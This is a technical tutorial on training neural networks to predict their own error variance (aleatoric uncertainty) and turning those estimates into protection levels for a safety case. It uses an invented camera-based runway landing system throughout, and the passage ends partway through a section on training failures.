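# Estimating Data Noise with a Neural Network's Own Outputs, and Using the Estimate in a Safety Case

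## Noise in the data, predicted bounds and operating limits

A neural network trained for regression, the task of predicting a number, normally returns one value for each input, such as a distance in metres for a photograph. The true value usually differs from the prediction, by much more for some inputs than for others. With a different output layer and training loss (the quantity that training reduces), the network can also estimate how widely the true value is likely to scatter around the prediction. Some of this scatter comes from noise in the data, and researchers call that part aleatoric uncertainty.

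The estimate matters most where another system acts on the prediction. In vision-based landing, a camera on an aircraft photographs the runway during the approach, a network finds the runway in the image, and software calculates the aircraft's position. *From Keypoints to Predictive Distributions* (2026) describes a system that feeds this position into a Kalman filter, an algorithm that combines readings from several sensors, weighting each according to its stated variance. The filter cannot use a position without a variance, and if the variance is too small, it gives a bad reading too much weight. A safety engineer needs stronger evidence, enough to claim that the error will almost never exceed the size at which it endangers the aircraft.

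### An invented landing system

Everything that follows uses one invented example, with numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic easy. An aircraft with a camera in its nose descends towards a runway. For each image, a network estimates the aircraft's sideways distance from the runway centreline in metres. The landing can safely continue with an error of up to 10 m to either side. The designers accept a larger error without a warning in at most 1 image in 1,000.

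Real systems compute the position in more steps. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Katz and colleagues, 2025) describes a network trained to locate the four corners of the runway and return a standard deviation for each coordinate. A geometric solver then finds the aircraft position that best fits the four corners. The invented network omits the geometric step, so there is only one number and one spread to consider.

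### Fog and an unfamiliar runway

Aleatoric uncertainty is the spread of the true value that remains for a given input, however much training data there is. For example, if fog blurs the edge of a runway across a band of pixels, several possible positions of the aircraft fit the same image. A thousand more foggy photographs in the training set would help the network estimate how wide that range of positions is, but would not show which position is correct for this image.

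A clear-day image of a grass strip without painted edge lines contains everything needed to fix the aircraft's position, and a pilot could judge it by eye. But the training set has no runways of this type, so the network has not learned what such an edge looks like, and its answer may be wrong by many metres. This is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from the model's limited knowledge and can shrink with more data or a better model. Here, training on photographs of grass strips would reduce it. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) compares not knowing whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail with waiting for a coin to land. A person may be equally unsure in both cases, but can resolve only the first by looking up the answer.

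The noise in the landing example is heteroscedastic, which means that its size depends on the input, and it is small in clear air and large in fog. (Noise of constant size is homoscedastic.) A single error figure averaged over all weather conditions would overstate the error on a clear day and understate it in fog, so the network estimates the spread separately for each image. *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* (Kendall and Gal, 2017) gives a similar case from estimating depth in photographs, where a richly textured scene with strong vanishing lines should allow a confident estimate and a blank wall should not.

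A noise estimate does not protect against errors on the grass strip. Kendall and Gal note that aleatoric uncertainty alone cannot identify inputs unlike the training data, and Valentin and colleagues warn that their network may make a severe error on such inputs while predicting a small spread. The edge of the strip is sharp, so the image shows none of the conditions under which the network learned to predict a large spread.

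### Splitting the variance

Many different networks would fit the same training data about equally well. An engineer can obtain a few of them by training several times from different random starting points. Kendall and Gal instead switched off random parts of one network at each prediction and treated the results as answers from different models. Let model number $m$ out of $M$ return a prediction $\mu_m$ and a noise variance $\sigma_m^2$ for the same image, and let $\bar\mu$ be the average prediction. The total predictive variance is then

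$$\text{total variance} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sigma_m^2 \;+\; \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}(\mu_m-\bar\mu)^2 .$$

The left-hand sum is the expected noise variance, which estimates the aleatoric part. The right-hand sum measures how far the plausible models disagree about the prediction itself, and it estimates the epistemic part. Three invented models give these results for the two images:

| Image | Predictions (m) | Noise variances (m²) | Mean noise variance (m²) | Variance of predictions (m²) | Total (m²) | Standard deviation (m) |
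|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar runway, fog | 4, 5, 6 | 8, 9, 10 | 9 | 0.67 | 9.67 | 3.11 |
| Grass strip, clear air | −4, 5, 14 | 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 54 | 55 | 7.42 |

Nearly all of the variance is noise in fog but disagreement on the grass strip. A designer who looked only at the noise output for the grass strip would see a standard deviation of just 1 m and miss nearly all of the variance.

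This formula adds variances, not standard deviations, so in fog, 3 m of noise and 0.82 m of disagreement combine to 3.11 m rather than 3.82 m. Gruber, Schenk and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning*, find the same in ordinary linear regression, where the width of a prediction interval (a range meant to contain the true value with a stated probability) is not the sum of a noise part and an estimation part. The split also depends on which models are used. If three networks have learned the same mistake, the variance of their predictions will be close to zero on an image that all of them get wrong. Tests on the trained network are needed to determine whether the two parts can be separated in practice.

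### Irreducible, given these inputs

Aleatoric uncertainty, which many authors call irreducible, is irreducible only with respect to the given inputs. Gruber and colleagues define it as $\operatorname{Var}(Y\mid x)$, the variance of the true value $Y$ once the input $x$ is known. They use a die roll to show how much this variance depends on what $x$ includes. The roll is pure chance to someone who knows only that the die is fair, but someone who could measure the starting position and every rotation could use mechanics to calculate the result.

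In the landing example $x$ is the camera image, and a radar could add a reading $Z$ that fog hardly affects. Gruber and colleagues, who name radar and lidar as inputs that a driving system may lack, apply the law of total variance to such a case:

$$\operatorname{Var}(Y\mid x)=\mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{Var}(Y\mid x,Z)\big]+\mathbb{E}\big[(\mathbb{E}[Y\mid x,Z]-\mathbb{E}[Y\mid x])^2\big],$$

where both outer averages run over the radar readings that could accompany this image. If the true noise variance with the camera alone is 9 m² and the radar brings it down to 1 m², then the other 8 m² was spread that the radar can explain. It counted as noise only because the system had no radar.

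Hüllermeier and Waegeman note that adding inputs, such as the extra sensor, lowers aleatoric uncertainty but raises epistemic uncertainty, because the model becomes harder to fit and needs more data. Still, the distinction between the two helps a designer decide where to spend money. If noise in fog is too large for the task, more photographs from the same camera will not help, and the remedy is a better sensor or a rule against landing in fog.

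### From a variance to a bound

A standard deviation of 3 m describes the usual size of the error, but it is not enough to calculate how often the error will exceed 10 m, because distributions with the same variance can have very different tails. Turning a variance into a bound also requires the shape of the error distribution and an allowed probability of exceeding the bound. *Integrity and Credibility in Navigation* (Yan, Song and colleagues, 2026) likewise distinguishes a reported standard deviation from a radius that contains the error with a stated probability.

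The usual choice of shape is the Gaussian, or normal, distribution, centred on the prediction. If the error may exceed the bound with probability $p$, counting both directions, then

$$\text{bound}=k\,\sigma,\qquad k=\Phi^{-1}\!\left(1-\frac{p}{2}\right),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard Gaussian's cumulative distribution function. The division by two is there because the error can fall to the left or to the right. For $p$ = 1 in 1,000 the multiplier $k$ is 3.29, and a standard deviation of 3 m gives a bound of 9.87 m.

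A correct variance does not guarantee a correct bound. Suppose two kinds of fog look identical to the camera and are equally common, and the error is Gaussian in both, with a variance of 4 m² in one and 14 m² in the other. A network given only the image can do no better than predict the average, 9 m². If the error were Gaussian with that variance, it would exceed 9.87 m in 1 case per 1,000, the intended rate. In the milder fog the error practically never exceeds that bound, but in the worse fog it does so about 8 times in 1,000, so the overall rate is about 4 in 1,000, four times what was intended. More generally, Gruber and colleagues show that when a model lacks a relevant input, the variance it can learn may be too large for some cases and too small for others.

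### The vocabulary of the safety argument

The operating limit, which navigation engineers call the alert limit, is the largest error at which a system can still safely rely on an output. In the example it is 10 m. It depends on the width of the runway and the handling of the aircraft, not on the network.

Nobody knows the true error during a landing, so a protection level is compared with the alert limit instead. The protection level is an error bound, computed during use, that the true error may exceed only with a stated small probability. According to *Integrity* (2011), an entry in Navipedia, the European Space Agency's reference work on satellite navigation, a navigation system counts as unavailable when its protection level exceeds the alert limit, whatever the actual error.

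Integrity risk is the probability that the error exceeds the operating limit without a timely warning. Navipedia leaves the warning out of its basic definition and says that no standard definition seems to exist. Yan and colleagues count only cases in which the system remains declared available and no effective warning arrives within the permitted delay, and the invented example uses their definition. The warning condition matters in practice because a system that withdraws a bad estimate in time has worked as intended.

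The operational design domain is the set of conditions in which the system is designed and permitted to work. For the landing system, it might include only paved runways with painted edges, in daylight and above a certain visibility, which would exclude grass strips. According to *LARD 2.0* (2026), studies of vision-based landing rarely describe their operational design domain in detail. This is a weakness of the field because any claim about coverage, the share of cases in which the true value falls inside the predicted bound, holds at best within a particular domain.

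A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. Rueß and Burton (2022) write in *Safe AI* that the main challenge for AI systems is making this argument convincing, and they stress that what counts as sufficiently safe depends on the society that bears the risk. They treat sensor noise, an unpredictable environment and the learned perception function as separate sources of uncertainty. An estimate of aleatoric uncertainty addresses only the noise, so the rest of the argument must still be made.

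### What the requirement demands of the network

The bound $k\sigma$ must stay within 10 m, so the standard deviation may not exceed $10/k$. With Gaussian errors and an allowed rate of 1 in 1,000, that is 10/3.29, or 3.04 m. At 1 in 10 million the multiplier rises to 5.33 and the largest permissible standard deviation falls to 1.88 m. A rate ten thousand times stricter thus costs less than half of the permitted spread, which looks like a bargain and is one only if the tails really are Gaussian. The same sum under other assumptions comes out differently:

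| Assumed error distribution | Multiplier at 1 in 1,000 | Largest standard deviation | Multiplier at 1 in 10 million | Largest standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 3.29 | 3.04 m | 5.33 | 1.88 m |
| Laplace (sharper peak, heavier tails) | 4.88 | 2.05 m | 11.40 | 0.88 m |
| Any distribution (Chebyshev's inequality) | 31.6 | 0.32 m | 3,162 | 0.003 m |

The last row shows the bound that the variance guarantees by itself, which is useless for a camera. The bound depends mostly on the assumed shape of the error distribution, and more so as the allowed miss rate gets smaller. For aviation, where allowed rates are very small, Navipedia lists accuracy requirements at 95% of errors and integrity requirements between 99.999% and 99.9999999%, or one miss in 100,000 to one in a billion. The example's rate of 1 in 1,000 is lax by comparison, but a few thousand labelled images can test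 it, while no affordable collection of images could directly test a rate of 1 in 10 million.

The bound also depends on which variance enters the formula. For the foggy image above, the noise variance alone gives a bound of 9.87 m, just inside the limit, while the total variance gives 10.23 m, just outside it. For the grass strip, the noise variance gives 3.29 m and the total variance gives 24.4 m, so the estimate would be rejected only if the total variance were used.

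Only part of the risk allowance can go to noise, because some must be reserved for faults. *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation* (Bruvik, Valentin and colleagues, 2026) uses the Gaussian multiplier for ordinary noise and adds a second term for undetected faults, such as a runway corner that the network has put in the wrong place. Valentin and colleagues show an image where their network placed the far end of the runway 184 m too close, an error that a spread of about a pixel does not account for. Bruvik and colleagues reserve half of the allowed risk for faults. If the designers of the invented system did the same, the risk allowed for noise would be 1 in 2,000, the multiplier would be 3.48 and the largest allowable standard deviation would be 2.87 m.

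Their simulations assumed four runway corners, noise of one pixel and a total allowed risk of 1 in 100,000. When another instrument supplied the aircraft's orientation, the sideways protection level 2 km from the runway was about 2.5 m, well within a 10 m limit. When the camera had to supply the orientation as well, the sideways and vertical levels were between 24 and 52 m, well over that limit. The calculation depends on an assumed fault rate of 1 in 10,000 per corner, since nobody has yet measured one for such networks.

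Finally, a miss rate is meaningful only with a unit, such as per image or per landing. The example allows 1 miss in 1,000 images, and an approach may produce 60 images or many more. If the errors were independent, 60 images at that rate would give a 5.8% chance of at least one miss per landing. Misses cluster because consecutive images share conditions such as fog, so the true figure is probably lower. Yan and colleagues therefore tie the integrity requirement to a specified operation and a prescribed period of exposure.

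The engineer first chooses an output that can express the spread and trains it in a way that avoids the failures such outputs are prone to. The engineer then tests whether the output measures noise or something else, and checks and corrects its coverage on held-out data (labelled examples not used for fitting). The next step is the comparison with the operating limit during use, and the last is the safety case.

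## Adding a variance output to a regression network

For each input, a mean-variance network returns a prediction and the variance of the error around it. *Deep Heteroskedastic Regression* (2026) uses the name for networks that output the mean and variance of a Gaussian distribution. An engineer can turn an ordinary regression network into a mean-variance network by adding an output and replacing the squared-error loss, without changing the training data.

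Nix and Weigend introduced the method in 1994 in *Learning Local Error Bars for Nonlinear Regression*, where they added a variance unit to a small network. Kendall and Gal adapted it to deep learning in 2017, using a convolutional network that splits at the end to output a value and a variance for each pixel of an image.

In the invented landing system, the body of the network turns the camera image into a list of features. One output layer, or head, uses these features to compute the predicted position $\mu$ in metres. A second head uses them to compute $s=\log\sigma^2$, the natural logarithm of the variance. This head can output any real number, because the variance $\sigma^2=e^s$ is always positive. For the earlier foggy image, an output of $s$ = 2.20 means a variance of about 9 m² and a standard deviation of about 3 m.

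### Deriving the loss

Suppose that the true position $y$ scatters around $\mu$ as a Gaussian with variance $\sigma^2$. The probability density at the observed position is then

$$p(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi\sigma^2}}\exp\!\left(-\frac{(y-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

Training should make this density high for the positions in the data. Taking the negative logarithm turns this into a quantity to minimise, the negative log-likelihood (NLL):

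$$-\log p(y\mid x)=\tfrac12\log\sigma^2+\frac{(y-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}+\tfrac12\log 2\pi .$$

Most programs omit the constant at the end. If $\sigma$ were constant, minimizing this loss would be the same as minimizing the squared error, so ordinary regression is a special case.

The difference $r=y-\mu$ is the residual. A larger $\sigma$ makes the residual term smaller but the log term larger, so the network cannot lower its loss by predicting a huge variance everywhere. For a residual of 2 m, the loss is:

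| σ (m) | Log term, ½ log σ² | Residual term, r²/(2σ²) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 1.19 |
| 4 | 1.39 | 0.12 | 1.51 |

The minimum is at $\sigma$ = 2 m, the size of the residual. A single residual is a poor estimate of noise, of course. With $n$ residuals at the same input, the average loss is

$$\tfrac12\log\sigma^2+\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\cdot\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n} r_i^2 ,$$

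and its minimum is where $\sigma^2$ equals the mean of the squared residuals. Four invented residuals of −5, 1, 1 and 3 m have a mean square of 9 m², so the best $\sigma$ is 3 m.

Nobody has to label the images with their noise, because the position labels supply the residuals, and the squared residuals serve as training targets for the variance. Nix and Weigend write that maximising the likelihood "invents" a target for the variance output, and they show that the output's weight update is equivalent to that of a separate network trained on squared errors. No image occurs twice in a real data set, but a network tends to give similar variances to images with similar features, so in effect it averages the squared residuals of similar images. The averaging fails if the network is flexible enough to fit each residual individually.

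Nix and Weigend tested the method on artificial data with a known, varying noise level. They trained on 1,000 points and evaluated on 100,000 new ones. On the new points, 67.0% of the errors were within one predicted standard deviation and 94.6% were within two, compared with 68.3% and 95.4% for an exact Gaussian.

### What the variance output converges to

Let the true mean at some input be $m$ and the true noise variance $v$. Averaged over the noise, the loss is

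$$\tfrac12\log\sigma^2+\frac{v+(m-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

The NLL is lowest only at the true mean and variance, $\mu=m$ and $\sigma^2=v$, as *Principled Input-Output-Conditioned Post-Hoc Uncertainty Estimation for Regression Networks* (Bramlage and Curio, 2025) also notes. The formula does not depend on the shape of the noise, so with enough data the variance can be right even when the errors are not Gaussian. The Gaussian assumption causes problems later, when someone multiplies $\sigma$ by 3.29 to get a bound.

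If the predicted mean is wrong, however, the variance output also includes its squared error. With a noise variance of 9 m² and a prediction 4 m from the true mean, the best $\sigma^2$ is 9 + 16 = 25 m², so the network outputs a standard deviation of 5 m instead of 3 m. Nix and Weigend say that their predicted error combines the noise in the system with the misfit of the model. It therefore estimates aleatoric uncertainty only to the extent that the predicted mean is correct.

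### The gradients

Training changes the weights according to the derivatives of the loss:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial\mu}=\frac{\mu-y}{\sigma^2},\qquad
\frac{\partial L}{\partial\sigma^2}=\frac{\sigma^2-r^2}{2\sigma^4},\qquad
\frac{\partial L}{\partial s}=\frac12\left(1-\frac{r^2}{\sigma^2}\right).$$

With a residual of 2 m and $\sigma$ = 1 m, the derivative with respect to $s$ is −1.5, so a training step raises the variance. With the same residual and $\sigma$ = 4 m, the derivative is 0.375, so the step lowers the variance.

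The gradient for the mean is the residual divided by the variance, so a 2 m residual has one-sixteenth of the influence on the prediction at $\sigma$ = 4 m that it has at $\sigma$ = 1 m. Nix and Weigend call this weighted regression. It can improve the prediction because the fit depends less on noisy examples and more on clean ones. Kendall and Gal add that it can reduce the effect of wrong labels. Early in training, however, a large residual may mean only that the network has not yet learned that kind of image, and the weighting then slows that learning.

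### Pseudocode and units

```
for each batch of images x with true positions y:
    features = body(x)
    mu  = mean_head(features)            # metres
    s   = logvar_head(features)          # any real number
    var = exp(s) + floor                 # square metres
    loss = average(0.5*log(var) + 0.5*(y - mu)**2 / var)
    update the weights to reduce loss

in use: return mu and sqrt(var)
```

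Kendall and Gal prefer the log variance to a direct variance output because it avoids a possible division by zero. Some designs instead use the softplus function, $\ln(1+e^c)$, which also turns any real number into a positive one. *Halo* (2026), a paper on forecasting, applies it to the scale of the predicted distribution. For large inputs, softplus grows in proportion to $c$, whereas the exponential multiplies the variance by about 2.7 each time $s$ increases by one. A single bad training step can therefore change the variance much more with the exponential.

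Whichever function they choose, designers have to record what the raw output means. *Single-Transit Parameter Estimation with Calibrated Uncertainties* (2026) uses a network to infer properties of a planet's passage across its star from the star's brightness over time. The network returns $\log\sigma$, not $\log\sigma^2$. Code that read $\log\sigma^2$ as $\log\sigma$ would report a standard deviation of 9 m for the foggy image instead of 3 m. The same paper rescales its training targets to a standard range and converts the predicted means and uncertainties back. If the landing system's designers divided all positions by 20 m before training, they would have to multiply the predicted standard deviation by 20 m and the predicted variance by 400 m².

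### A wrong weight on the log term

The log term needs a weight of exactly ½ if the residual term is $r^2/(2\sigma^2)$. Suppose a programmer writes $\log\sigma^2$ instead of $\tfrac12\log\sigma^2$. Setting the derivative with respect to $\sigma^2$ to zero gives

$$\frac{1}{\sigma^2}-\frac{r^2}{2\sigma^4}=0\quad\Longrightarrow\quad\sigma^2=\frac{r^2}{2},$$

so the best $\sigma$ is too small by a factor of $\sqrt2$. For the 2 m residual it is 1.41 m.

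The mistake is easy to make because the same loss is written in different ways. *Amplitude Uncertainties Everywhere All at Once* (Bahl, Elmer and colleagues, 2026), on training networks to replace slow calculations in particle physics, gives the log term as $\log\sigma$. This is correct, since $\log\sigma=\tfrac12\log\sigma^2$, but an engineer who copies it into a program where the variable holds the variance doubles the log term's weight. *Heteroscedastic Neural Surrogate Modeling for Robust and Rapid Bayesian Inference* (2026) instead puts a single ½ in front of a bracket, $\tfrac12[e^{-s}r^2+s]$, and losing the bracket also doubles that weight. Leaving the ½ out of both terms is harmless, because it doubles the whole loss without moving the minimum.

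In the landing example, the network would output 2.12 m in fog where the true standard deviation is 3 m, and the bound would shrink from 9.87 m to 6.98 m. With Gaussian errors, the true error would exceed that bound in about 20 images per 1,000 instead of 1. The system would also accept images with a true standard deviation of up to 4.30 m, because the network's estimates for them would be no higher than 3.04 m.

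The opposite mistake, a weight of ¼ on the log term, makes $\sigma$ too large by a factor of $\sqrt2$. Bramlage and Curio's printed objective for their variance model can be read this way, since it has one factor of ½ before the sum and another on the log term. Their general formula has the right weights.

Checking prediction accuracy is unlikely to expose either mistake. All the variances are wrong by the same factor, so the relative weighting of the images stays the same and the predicted positions hardly change. A better test is to fix the residual at 2 m and minimise the loss over $s$ alone. The minimum should be at $s = \log 4 \approx 1.39$, but the doubled log term moves it to 0.69. Over the training data, the average of $r^2/\sigma^2$ should be near 1 with the correct loss and near 2 with the doubled log term.

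### One body or two

*Halo* describes two ways to add a variance output. The mean and the variance can come from two full copies of the network, which doubles its size and may mean learning the same features twice, or from two output heads on one shared body, which is often sufficient. *Halo* reports that both generally did better than a network without a variance output.

*Heteroscedastic Neural Surrogate Modeling for Robust and Rapid Bayesian Inference* is a recent paper that applies the shared design to fusion research. Its network is a fast substitute for a physical model of measurements on hot plasma. Four shared layers of 256 units feed two heads, one returning the expected light spectrum and the other a log variance for each channel. The noise rises sharply at the edges of spectral features, where the random arrival of photons matters most, and a single variance for the whole spectrum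 would not capture this change.

*Optimal Training of Mean Variance Estimation Neural Networks* (Sluijterman, Cator and Heskes, 2023) describes the original design as two sub-networks that share only the input, and the modern one as a network with a second output node. But Nix and Weigend's original network was between the two, because its variance unit had its own hidden layer, which received both the input and the features learned for the mean. Nix and Weigend report worse results when the variance had to rely directly on the features for the mean, and recommend full separation only if the mean and variance functions have nothing in common.

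In the landing system, features that locate a runway edge may discard the overall haziness of the image, which is useless for finding the position but very informative about the error. As a precaution, the variance can have its own small hidden layer with access to earlier features, which adds little computation. Having separate parts for the mean and the variance also lets the designers limit the complexity of each by a different amount, as Sluijterman and colleagues recommend.

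Bramlage and Curio add a separate variance network to a finished model without changing the model. The variance network receives both the input and the model's prediction. In their tests, a variance network given only the prediction failed to recover how the noise varied. Adding a separate network suits a team that cannot retrain its position network or does not want to repeat tests that network has already passed.

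### A floor under the variance

When a residual is exactly zero, the residual term vanishes and the loss falls without limit as $\sigma$ approaches zero. A floor on $\sigma$ prevents this. Where possible, the floor should reflect a known property of the measurement, because a tiny constant such as one millionth only prevents numerical errors.

Nix and Weigend set a minimum variance of 0.25 in a test on laser measurements that had been rounded to whole numbers, because rounding can shift a value by up to 0.5. In *Determination of the HERA coherent diffractive J/ψ production cross section*, Baihaqi, Setyadi and colleagues (2025) had only 108 data points from particle collisions, but each came with a published measurement error. They added the square of that error to the variance that the network learned, so the total could never fall below the known measurement variance. If survey equipment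 in the landing example measured the true positions with an error that had a standard deviation of 0.1 m, the minimum variance would be 0.01 m².

The pseudocode adds the floor to the variance. *Functional Distribution Networks (FDN)* (2025) suggests clipping the log variance to a reasonable range, mainly to stop it from growing out of control early in training. But simple clipping makes the gradient zero outside the range, so an example whose output lies there no longer helps to bring it back.

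### Several outputs with correlated errors

A network that predicts several quantities can be trained to output one variance for each by summing the losses. In this diagonal design, each variance is still correct by itself, but the network doesn't estimate how errors in the different quantities are correlated. Those correlations matter when another program combines the predictions.

Suppose a variant of the landing network estimates the sideways positions of the left and right runway edges, each with a standard deviation of 3 m, and software takes the midpoint as the centreline. Fog tends to shift both estimates in the same direction, and their errors have a correlation of 0.8. The variance of the midpoint is then ¼(9 + 9 + 2 × 7.2) = 8.1 m², a standard deviation of 2.85 m. Software that treated the errors as independent would calculate 4.5 m², or 2.12 m. Its bound for 1 miss in 1,000 would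 be 6.98 m instead of 9.36 m, and the true error would exceed it about 14 times in 1,000. For the width of the runway, which is the difference between the edges, assuming independence overstates the uncertainty, giving a standard deviation of 4.24 m instead of 1.90 m.

The remedy is to predict a full covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which holds the variances on its diagonal and the covariances elsewhere. With $\mathbf r$ as the list of residuals, the loss becomes

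$$L=\tfrac12\log\det\Sigma+\tfrac12\,\mathbf r^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\mathbf r .$$

A network's unconstrained outputs may not form a valid covariance matrix. *Multivariate Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (Russell and Reale, 2019) predicts each variance through an exponential and each correlation through a function that keeps it between −1 and 1. With three or more predicted quantities, these constraints do not guarantee a valid matrix. For example, three quantities cannot have pairwise correlations of 0.9, 0.9 and −0.9.

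The Cholesky form does guarantee a valid matrix. The network returns the entries of a triangular matrix with a positive diagonal, and multiplying this matrix by its transpose gives the covariance. For the two runway edges:

$$\Sigma=LL^{\top},\qquad
L=\begin{pmatrix}3&0\\2.4&1.8\end{pmatrix},\qquad
\Sigma=\begin{pmatrix}9&7.2\\7.2&9\end{pmatrix}.$$

An exponential or softplus keeps the diagonal of $L$ positive, and the entry below the diagonal can take any value. The program solves $L\mathbf z=\mathbf r$ from the top row down, which avoids inverting $\Sigma$. The loss is the sum of the logarithms of the diagonal entries of $L$ plus half the squared length of $\mathbf z$. If both edges are off by 3 m in the same direction, the squared length is 1.11. If the errors are in opposite directions, it is 10, because such an error is much rarer. The diagonal design would give 2 in both cases. *Covariance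 Prediction via Convex Optimization* (2021) credits Williams with perhaps the first network of this kind, in 1996, which returned the Cholesky entries of the inverse covariance.

A full covariance for $k$ quantities needs $k(k+1)/2$ outputs besides the means, which is 3 for the two edges and 36 for the eight coordinates of four runway corners. *Multivariate Standardized Residuals for Conformal Prediction* (2025) warns that large matrices take a lot of computation and are prone to overfitting. The paper starts training with the off-diagonal entries near zero and the diagonal at the overall spread of the targets, so the network initially predicts nearly independent errors and then learns correlations.

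Russell and Reale measured how much predicting the correlations improves a velocity estimate. Their network estimated the 3D position of a simulated object from single images, and a Kalman filter combined the positions into a velocity. They kept the predicted positions fixed and changed only the uncertainty given to the filter. The mean velocity error was 2.00 mm/s with one fixed covariance for all images, 1.87 mm/s with predicted variances alone, and 1.36 mm/s with a predicted full covariance, so most of the gain came from the correlations.

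On real driving footage with a standard filter, the full covariance reduced the error in heading from 0.205 to 0.183 degrees per pair of frames, but the error in distance stayed at about 0.16 m, slightly worse than with a fixed covariance. Russell and Reale attribute the poor result to errors that persisted from frame to frame, which the standard filter treats as independent. A covariance matrix for a single image does not describe this dependence. A landing approach would have the same problem because it produces a long run of similar images.

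A network that outputs a full covariance can also be hard to train. In *Using Distributional Regression Networks to Retrieve Cloud Properties from Solar Satellite Channels*, Franzoni, Bülte and colleagues (2026) predict five cloud properties and their covariance in Cholesky form. Training with the NLL was unstable because some predicted variances became very small, and the resulting models had larger errors. They therefore trained their main model with the energy score, a loss they estimate from random samples of the predicted distribution.

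## Why variance outputs fail in training, and the repairs

Variances close to zero made training unstable in the cloud model of Franzoni and colleagues. A variance can also collapse without visibly disturbing training, and the network then greatly underestimates the noise in new images. Two other common faults are that training gives too little weight to images the network fits badly, and that the network's features lack the information needed to predict the variance.

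### Variances that collapse with the residuals

A large network can fit every training position exactly, noise included. The residuals then approach zero, and so does the predicted variance, because the best $\sigma^2$ is the mean squared residual. When the residual is zero, the derivative of the loss with respect to $\sigma^2$ is $1/(2\sigma^2)$, which is always positive and grows as the variance shrinks, so training lowers the variance faster and faster. *Deep Heteroskedastic Regression* calls this variance overfitting. Wong-Toi, Boyd and colleagues (2023) point out in *Understanding Pathologies of Deep Heteroskedastic Regression* that even a heavily constrained network may fit one training value exactly by chance. Setting a minimum variance keeps the loss finite but leaves the estimate far too small.

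Suppose the landing network's residuals on foggy training images have shrunk to a standard deviation of 0.3 m, while its errors on new foggy images still have a standard deviation of 3 m. The network outputs 0.3 m as its standard deviation for the new images too. The bound for 1 miss in 1,000 is then 0.99 m, and the error exceeds it in about 74% of new foggy images. The earlier check for a wrongly weighted log term does not detect the problem, because the average of $r^2/\sigma^2$ on the training images is still 1. On held-out foggy images the average is 100, and the NLL is 48.8 per image, compared with 1.60 if the network had output 3 m.

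*Deep Heteroskedastic Regression* gives real cases in its Appendix B.7. It scores several networks on test data before and after multiplying all their variances by one constant chosen on held-out data. Lower scores are better. QM9 is a collection of molecules with their computed properties, including the internal energy at absolute zero ($U_0$) and the energy of the highest occupied orbital. UTKFace contains photographs of faces labelled with age, and the last two data sets contain tabular data. β-NLL is a modified loss explained below.

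| Target | Plain NLL loss, before | After | β-NLL loss, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QM9, $U_0$ | 28.5 | −2.93 | 30.1 | −2.86 |
| QM9, orbital energy | 281 | −1.94 | 62.0 | −1.92 |
| UTKFace, age | 27.4 | 3.37 | 12.1 | 3.32 |
| California Housing | 0.679 | 0.546 | 0.449 | 0.434 |
| Year | 3.43 | 3.38 | 3.37 | 3.35 |

The networks for the two tables stopped training early, probably before they could fit their data exactly, and their variances needed little correction.

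The collapsed variances are often still larger for noisier inputs, so a single constant can repair their scale. But rescaling cannot restore differences that training has erased. On $U_0$ the rescaled network scores −2.93, hardly better than the −2.85 of a network with one variance for all molecules. Plots in the paper show almost the same variance for every molecule on this target and three related energies.

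### Penalising the mean and the variance separately

Regularisation, a penalty on large weights, can keep the network from fitting the noise. Wong-Toi and colleagues use one network for the mean, with weights $\theta$, and another for the inverse variance, with weights $\phi$. They minimise

$$\rho\,L+(1-\rho)\big[\gamma\lVert\theta\rVert^2+(1-\gamma)\lVert\phi\rVert^2\big],$$

where $L$ is the NLL, $\rho$ sets the weight of the data against the penalties, and $\gamma$ divides the penalty between the two networks. They trained networks across the whole range of both settings and found five kinds of result:

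| Penalties | Predicted mean | Predicted spread |
|---|---|---|
| Both very strong | Flat | Constant |
| Strong on the mean | Flat | Adapts to the large residuals |
| Moderate on the mean, weak on the variance | Does not overfit | Matches each single residual |
| Weak on the mean | Passes through the training points | Near zero |
| Balanced | Follows the data | Follows the noise |

A flat mean is the opposite failure to variance overfitting. The landing network would output roughly the same position for every image and treat the aircraft's real movements as noise. According to Wong-Toi and colleagues, even a very small penalty on the mean can produce this result if the variance is free to absorb the residuals.

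Results often changed abruptly from one kind to another, which Wong-Toi and colleagues compare to a phase transition in physics. To test whether this depended on the architecture, they replaced both networks with arbitrary smooth functions and penalised steepness instead of weights. The numerical solution showed a similar pattern, though some boundaries were softer. An engineer who tunes the penalties in coarse steps could therefore jump from a flat mean to a collapsed variance and miss the useful settings between them.

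They advise searching only along the line $\rho=1-\gamma$, which should cross the balanced region. With 20 values of each setting, this means training 20 models instead of 400. On solar-flux data from a climate model, the chosen model had a mean squared error of 0.29, compared with 0.49 for β-NLL.

The comparisons on smaller data sets are harder to trust. On the yacht data, β-NLL had an error of 340. The targets were standardised, so always predicting their average would give an error of about 1. Training had evidently failed, which did not happen in the original β-NLL experiments, where a smaller network was used on the same data. On the housing data, the line search itself chose a model with an error of 1.22, no better than predicting the average.

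Even 20 training runs may be too many for a large network. *Deep Heteroskedastic Regression* also questions whether a penalty should prevent the network from fitting the training data exactly. Very large networks can keep improving on new data after they reach an exact fit, so the penalty could make their predictions worse.

### Images that training neglects

Dividing the mean's gradient by $\sigma^2$ slows learning on images the network does not yet fit. If two images have equal residuals, the one with $\sigma$ = 5 m has one-hundredth the influence of the one with $\sigma$ = 0.5 m.

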